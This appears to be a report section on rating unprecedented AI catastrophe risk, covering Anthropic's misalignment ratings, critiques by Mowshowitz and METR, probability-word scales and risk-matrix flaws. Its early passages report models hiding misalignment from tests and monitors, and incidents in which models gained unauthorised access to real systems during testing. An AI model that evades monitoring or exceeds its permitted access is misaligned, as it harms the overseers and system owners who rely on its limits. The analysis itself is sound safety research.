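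| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Mowshowitz accepts the equations as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure what goes into them. There is also no rule for multiplying "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely", so Anthropic has to judge the product as well as the factors. Addition is a little easier, because a total can't be smaller than its largest part. Mowshowitz points out that since Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate engineering as "low", the total could not have been "very low".

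Much of the argument rests on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get round tests and monitoring without leaving signs. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe, pervasive misalignment, and it treats this as evidence that there is none, since a misaligned model that couldn't hide it would probably have shown signs. If the models can hide misalignment, the lack of signs is much weaker evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail as well. In a reactor, this would be called a common-cause failure, as when two cooling systems both stop because they share a power supply.

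Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would usually have to try several times to do serious damage, which gives monitors several chances to catch it. If monitors catch one attempt in five and the attempts are independent, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But if they cannot recognise that type of action, they will miss all ten. Anthropic makes this argument only for harm that it could reverse after finding it.

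Mowshowitz finds the argument weakest for unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic thinks the harm from such misalignment is somewhat likely to be preventable, but unknown misalignment has already escaped detection, so there is less reason to trust safeguards that depend on detection. Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that eight routes are enough. Anthropic prepared for those eight, so it may be much better defended against them than against a route it hasn't thought of.

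### Why the rating changed

On 30 July 2026, two weeks before the August report, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were taking cybersecurity tests with their cyber safeguards switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

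Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. In the system card it later released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty". It said the arguments in the August report still pointed to a "very low" covered risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less sure of them.

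Doubt about an argument can justify raising a probability. Suppose the five-year chance of a catastrophe is 0.03% if Anthropic's account of its models is right, and 10% if the models can hide from their monitors. Someone who is 99% sure of the account should put the overall chance at 0.13%, and someone who is 95% sure should put it at 0.53%. On the UK register's scale, the first figure is "very low" and the second is "low". In both cases, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the account is wrong. The UK's method scores likelihood and confidence separately, but Anthropic combined them in one word, so readers can't tell from the rating alone whether the models had become more dangerous or the company less certain.

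Anthropic found another incident after the August report. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models also had internet access. In that set, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system in January 2026. A month later, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low". After discovering the incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

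None of the four incidents was an attempt to sabotage Anthropic. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the usual safeguards were off. The incidents matter more as evidence of how well Anthropic detects misbehavior. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered the first three only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, and asks whether it would notice more serious misbehavior.

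A safeguard can also be missing without outsiders knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report, that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. This concerns misuse rather than misalignment, but any rating of residual risk depends on which safeguards are running.

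### METR's reviews

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating. Their best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

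The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

If a rating depends on models' limited capabilities, the company has to revise it as models improve. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, it described Opus 4.6 as highly capable at many tasks that take a specialist hours, and by April it described Mythos Preview as highly capable at tasks that take hours or days. It noted that neither model was fully reliable. This argument for a low rating weakened a great deal within six months, while the rating stayed at "very low". If the August rating also depends mainly on limited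 capabilities, better models could make "low" wrong even if they behave the same in tests.

METR also criticized Anthropic's February report, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the report, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

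Much of Anthropic's case on automated research came from a survey of 16 of its own staff, so one changed answer would move the result by six percentage points. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, even if all 16 agreed that a model could not do a researcher's job, as many as 17% of similar staff could think that it could. People who work with a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but they are judging what it can do. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how people use the model and what safeguards are in place. Tests cannot easily replace the survey. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

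An inadequate argument can still have a correct conclusion. METR later agreed that the risk from automated research was low for the models of July 2026. But readers have little besides the argument to help them judge the likelihood of an outcome that has never happened.

### How people read "unlikely"

Intelligence agencies ran into the same problem in the 1950s. Sherman Kent, a historian who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, describes it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When an official asked what this meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

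Kent proposed fixed percentages for such phrases, and several organisations have since adopted their own. The table gives the ranges for "very unlikely" and "unlikely", or for the nearest phrase on each scale.

| Scale | "Very unlikely" or nearest phrase | "Unlikely" or nearest phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") | 20–40% ("probably not") |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 0–10% | 0–33% |
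| US intelligence agencies | 5–20% | 20–45% |
| UK intelligence yardstick | 10–20% ("highly unlikely") | 25–35% |

A 3% chance is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but too small for that term on the US scale. All four scales are also coarse at the low end, where catastrophes belong. None of these phrases separates a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, although the IPCC also uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%.

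Readers may not follow a published definition. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to assign numbers to the probability terms in sentences from IPCC reports. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more likely than it was meant to be. Their answers were closer to the official meaning when the sentence included the numerical range.

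The gap can be much wider for rare events. European drug regulators use "very rare" for side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2002), in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, found that people put the chance of a "very rare" side effect at 4% on average, at least 400 times the official figure. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people gave the same phrase a higher number when the outcome was worse. A member of the public may therefore take "very low risk of catastrophe" to mean a higher probability than the company intended, while a specialist used to very small probabilities may take it to mean a lower one.

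Applied to the August report, these differences are large enough to change a rating. Suppose a pervasively misaligned model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody stopped it. One reader takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" to be prevented as 70%, and gets 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. Another takes them as 20% and 55%, and gets 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.9%. Each reading of "very unlikely" fits one of the official scales. The results differ by a factor of 30, and on the UK register's scale the first would be "very low" and the second "low".

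### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and covers four main risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk.

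Signatories may express the estimate in numbers, words or a mixture of the two. The code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a matrix with ranges in percentages and euros. A company can therefore write "moderate" without ever giving a percentage. Signatories also have to define their own levels of risk, largely in terms of what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

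The code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on what they are. They add that California's law also leaves the details of risk assessment largely undefined.

That law, SB 53, passed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much more specific about harm than Anthropic's. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

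- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

An incident that killed 60 people could meet this definition but would be far too small to destabilise global systems. It would be level 3 on the AI severity scale, two levels below "catastrophic". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a disaster of roughly that size was much more likely than one that killed a tenth of humanity. A risk that is "low" under Anthropic's definition might therefore not be low under California's. Anthropic deals with the legal definition in a separate compliance document.

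SB 53 specifies how much harm counts, but not how probable the harm must be before the risk is "material". The EU code requires a probability, but does not define "unlikely" or set a maximum acceptable probability. Neither sets a standard period for the estimate to cover. Two companies could both rate loss of control as "low" when one means a 1 in 50 chance over the life of a model and the other means a 1 in 50,000 chance over the next year.

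## How can a scale be built to hold unprecedented events?

A scale for unprecedented events has to define its terms in numbers, extend low enough to distinguish small probabilities, and work without a record of past incidents. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale intended to do all three. The framework, by researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapts the nuclear industry's methods to general-purpose AI.

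### Likelihood levels tied to dice and cards

Assessors using the framework write scenarios for each relevant property of an AI system, such as a skill or a type of access. They split each scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before, and place the result on a scale of nine likelihood levels. Levels LL-1 to LL-8 each cover a factor of ten. Everyday examples illustrate the levels, and the table compares some of these examples with their true odds.

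| Level | Odds | Example in the framework | True odds of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 or more likely | Rolling a six | 1 in 6 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A double six three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush in poker | About 1 in 65,000 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind in poker | 1 in 4,165 |
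| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush in poker | 1 in 649,740 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A lottery jackpot | Depends on the lottery |
| LL-0 | Less than 1 in a trillion | A perpetual motion machine | Impossible |

Four of these examples are at the wrong level. An assessor who thought an AI disaster about as likely as three double sixes in a row would choose LL-6 going by the example, but LL-4 going by the odds. The scale also has no level for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, though both faults are easy to correct.

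Dice and cards help an assessor picture what 1 in 10,000 means, but they provide no evidence that an AI disaster is that likely. An assessor can calculate the odds of a poker hand by counting the possible hands, but has no such count for the ways an AI system could fail. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, that examples may narrow what assessors imagine, and that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to validate.

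Assessors also have to be clear about whether they are rating one attempt or a whole period. The notes to the scale describe the odds per attempt, but the instructions ask for the probability over a period such as one or five years. An attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, which is two levels higher on the scale.

The framework has six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. A fixed table converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate. The final report shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so averaging can't hide a serious risk. But this means that ten independent scenarios with a 5% chance each get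 the same rating as one alone, even though the chance that at least one happens is 40%.

### How a matrix ranks risks in the wrong order

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 0.15% chance of killing 10 million people, and a dam failure has a 20% chance of killing 1,000. A common type of matrix multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score.

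| | Pandemic | Dam failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15% | 20% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 15,000 | 200 |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 4 |
| Severity score | 5 | 3 |
| Product of the scores | 5 | 12 |

The pandemic has 75 times the dam failure's expected death toll but less than half its score. The likelihood scores are those the UK register's bands would give. On the AI severity scale, 1,000 deaths would score 4 instead of 3, and the dam failure would score 16 to the pandemic's 5.

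The error arises because the scores shrink the real differences by unequal amounts. The dam failure is 133 times as likely as the pandemic, but its likelihood score is four times as high. The pandemic kills 10,000 times as many people, but its severity score is only 1.7 times as high.

Wisakanto and colleagues' table gives both events a risk level of 7. This is better than ranking them in the wrong order, but it hides the 75-fold difference between them. In most of the table, one step in severity changes the risk level about as much as one step in likelihood, but a likelihood step is a factor of ten, while the two severity steps between 700 and 3.5 million deaths are factors of 57 and 88.

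The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why better scores cannot fully solve the problem. On a chart of probability against impact, risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve. A matrix divides the chart into rectangular cells, so these curves cut across the cells, and no colouring ranks every risk correctly.

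Cox therefore starts from a weaker condition, that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. This rules out a red cell in the bottom row, because the lowest likelihood band includes probabilities close to zero, so each of its cells includes risks close to zero, however severe the outcome. Cox adds that a small change should not turn a rating straight from green to red, and that equal risks should share a colour as far as possible. Together, these conditions require the whole bottom row to be green. On such a matrix, an assessor who puts an AI catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band by default also gives it the lowest priority.

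According to Cox, typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They do worst when common hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, and can then be less accurate than ranking at random. Many hazards in a national register follow this pattern.

Organisations still need some way to compare risks, and Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, "strongly recommend" that AI developers use matrices to do so. They also mention a version that replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of whatever is at stake. Vulnerability may be easier to judge for an event with no record, but it doesn't show how often anyone will exploit it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people particularly favour matrices when they have little or no data. Wrong rankings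 are also hardest to notice when data is that limited.

### A floor for the lowest band

A register can avoid part of Cox's problem by giving its lowest band a floor and adding bands below it. The UK's bottom band could be split into 0.01–0.2%, 0.0001–0.01%, and below 0.0001%. A pandemic in the first of these bands that would kill 10 million people has an expected toll of at least 1,000 deaths. The dam failure's expected toll is at most 250 (25% of 1,000), so a matrix could safely colour the pandemic's cell red.

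The new bands are wider than the UK's usual factor of five because nobody can estimate such small probabilities that finely, but this means two risks in the same band may differ a hundredfold. Assessors also need a reason to choose 0.001% over 0.1%, and for an unprecedented event they may not have one.

### An interval in place of a point

An assessor who can't choose a band can give an interval, such as 0.01% to 10%. This shows the uncertainty better than a dot on a matrix, but anyone ranking the risk against others still needs a single number. If every order of magnitude in that interval is equally plausible, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.3%, which is "low" on the UK scale, but the average probability is 1.4%, which is "medium". The average is the right figure for calculating expected losses, and it depends mostly on the top of the interval, where evidence is often weakest.

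Severity may also need to be shown as a range. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots 24 AI risks by expected severity and by the likelihood of significant harm, with lines that show how far safeguards might move each one. Users can also see the full spread of expert probabilities across five severity levels. The spread matters because a risk that always causes level 3 harm has the same average severity as one that is equally likely to cause level 1 or level 5 harm.

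### A separate rating for the evidence

Two risks can both be rated at 1% even though one figure comes from a century of records and the other from a short meeting. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) proposes adding a judgement of the strength of knowledge to the risk matrix. Assessors would also rank the assumptions behind each rating and look for possible surprises. Aven's lecture slides on food safety, *representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, call food safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that probability is strong enough, so a "very low" rating based on weak evidence would not be sufficient.

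Climate scientists have used a similar system for years. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. Authors use both ratings to set a level of confidence, which they keep separate from likelihood. How much they should report depends on what they know.

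| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, or its order of magnitude | A confidence level if possible |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| A probability or a full distribution | That probability or distribution, if confidence is high or very high |

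Most AI catastrophes would belong in the top row, or at best the second, so a figure such as 0.6% would not meet the standard. The guidance also warns against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The equivalent mistake on a five-band register is to choose "medium" because nobody knows the likelihood. But Mastrandrea and colleagues still want authors to cover unlikely disasters, and encourage them to describe extreme outcomes in words when they can't give numbers.

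Evidence ratings also have problems. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* finds that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. O'Reilly, in *Uncertainty*, says the specialised wording makes the reports harder to read. A hurried reader could easily take "low confidence" to mean "low risk".

Assessors can also count the same doubt twice. One might raise a probability from 0.1% to 0.5% because the argument for the lower figure could be wrong, and a colleague might then move the risk up another band because the evidence is weak. The register should state whether the probability already allows for this doubt.

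### "Not rated" entries

A register can list an event and mark its likelihood "not rated" when even an interval would be arbitrary. This corresponds to the top row of the climate guidance, and it prevents readers from mistaking ignorance for a low probability. However, an official who sorts the register by score will find the entry at the bottom or not at all, so the entry also needs a severity rating, a reason for the blank, a date for trying again, and a default. For example, planners could treat the risk as "medium" until someone rates it. This reintroduces a rating, but readers can see that it is a policy and not an estimate.

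### Fixed rules for unacceptable outcomes

A register can also include requirements that apply whatever the likelihood. Touzet and colleagues sketch a scheme in which AI developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance. They also want firm guarantees for the most severe outcomes and, because current AI systems are too opaque to provide these, call for research into systems whose safety people can prove.

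Wisakanto and colleagues cite an aviation requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophe to show this from the record alone, so engineers instead analyse how the aircraft's parts could fail.

A national register could require a responsible department, a response plan and tested safeguards for any outcome that would cause more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It could exempt an outcome if assessors have strong evidence that its probability is below 1 in 100,000. This rule follows Aven's two conditions and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exempt the outcome.

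The rule has a sharp cutoff, so it covers a $101 billion loss but not a $99 billion one. Someone can also invent a story in which almost any hazard crosses the cutoff, so the rule has to require a plausible path to a loss that large. Like a capability threshold, the rule works best when the safeguards it requires are cheap.

### A sample entry for a $100 billion cyberattack

The remedies work best together, as an example can show. The unprecedented event is a single cyberattack that causes more than $100 billion in direct losses worldwide, in which AI does work the attackers could not have done themselves. Its likelihood is rated over two years, the period the UK register uses for other malicious acts. All the probabilities and incident counts in the table below are illustrative.

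| Method | Illustrative input | Chance over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario steps | 30 attempts a year. AI gets attackers into a major software supplier (0.2), the attack spreads to its customers (0.1), and losses pass $100 billion before anyone contains it (0.005) | 0.6%, or 0.02–15% if all three probabilities are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction |
| Expert panel | 20 experts who all answer this exact question | Median 1%, with the middle half from 0.2% to 5% |
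| Precursor events | Four recorded break-ins at suppliers in the past two years, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of going on to cause the full loss | 0.2%, or 0.02–5% if two-thirds of break-ins went unreported and the later steps may be wrong |
| Capability threshold | Leading models break into the hardest simulated network | None |

The panel needs its own question because existing surveys cover broader categories of events. Saeri and colleagues' figure for weapons and cyberattacks together is about 9% over two years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion is roughly 7%. Both figures were converted to two years at a constant rate. Either would be too high for this attack alone.

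The scenario and the incident record give different figures for the first step. Sixty attempts in two years, each with a 0.2 chance of getting in, should have produced 12 break-ins, but the record contains four. Either two-thirds went unreported or the 0.2 is too high. The two methods' figures for the later steps match only because both use the same guesses. If the shared 0.005 should be 0.015, both estimates triple.

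The capability test gives no probability, but it is relevant to the 0.2 estimate of the attackers' chance of getting in. If attackers got past the safeguards on the newest models and that chance rose to 0.6, the scenario estimate would rise to 1.8% and the rating would change from "low" to "medium".

Averaging the three probabilities would hide all this. The entry should keep the disagreement and explain it.

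| Field | Entry (likelihoods and incident counts illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Severity | Level 5, "catastrophic", on the AI severity scale |
| Safeguards assumed | Those now in place, including limits on access to the strongest models |
| Likelihood over two years | 0.2–5%, "low" to "medium". Extremes of 0.02% and 15% are possible |
| Evidence | Limited |
| Agreement | Low |
| Main disagreement | The scenario implies 12 break-ins in two years, and the record shows four |
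| Weakest assumption | The 0.005 chance that losses pass $100 billion. No data |
| Fixed rule | Applies. The response plan and tested safeguards are required at any likelihood |
| Reasons to revise early | An attack spreads from a supplier to its customers, or attackers gain access to a much stronger model |

The entry has to name its severity scale because other scales would rate the same loss differently. In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, a $100 billion loss falls in the fourth of six levels, which starts at $40 billion. Most of the framework's other thresholds value a death at $10 million. If the fourth level did too, it would start at $400 billion, and the attack would drop to the third level.

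Even an interval this wide allows some comparisons. The cyberattack's expected loss over two years is at least $200 million at the bottom of the main range and $5 billion at the top. A flood with a 3% chance of causing $2 billion in damage has an expected loss of $60 million, so the cyberattack ranks higher throughout the range. A storm with a 10% chance of causing $20 billion in damage has an expected loss of $2 billion. The interval is too wide to determine whether the storm or the cyberattack is the larger risk, so the register should show them as tied.

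### Does any number invite false confidence?

Some researchers would object to putting any probability in that entry. Aven (2010) reports the view of Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar, that risk assessment is irrational and unscientific without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes. A practical worry is that the notes on evidence are the part of the entry most likely to be lost as it is passed on. Officials may copy "0.2–5%" into a briefing, someone may shorten it to "about 1%", and a minister may then treat it as a measurement.

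The usual reply is that leaving the event out also ranks it. A department that divides its budget among the listed risks gives an unlisted one nothing, as if it had rated that risk below all the others. Decisions imply probabilities even when nobody writes them down. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of the $100 billion attack. A government that can afford the safeguard but rejects it as too expensive is acting as if that chance were below 0.02%, since half of 0.02% of $100 billion is $10 million. Officials would probably find that figure no easier to defend in public than 0.6%.

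This reply justifies listing the event, but it doesn't make any estimate more accurate. Stirling's objection remains strong against a single percentage given without reasons. It is weaker against a wide interval that readers can trace to its assumptions, and weaker still against a "not rated" entry with a default and a fixed rule. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a lack of precise data should lead to more caution when the stakes are this high. An agency can follow that advice without claiming to know the probability, at least where safeguards are cheap.
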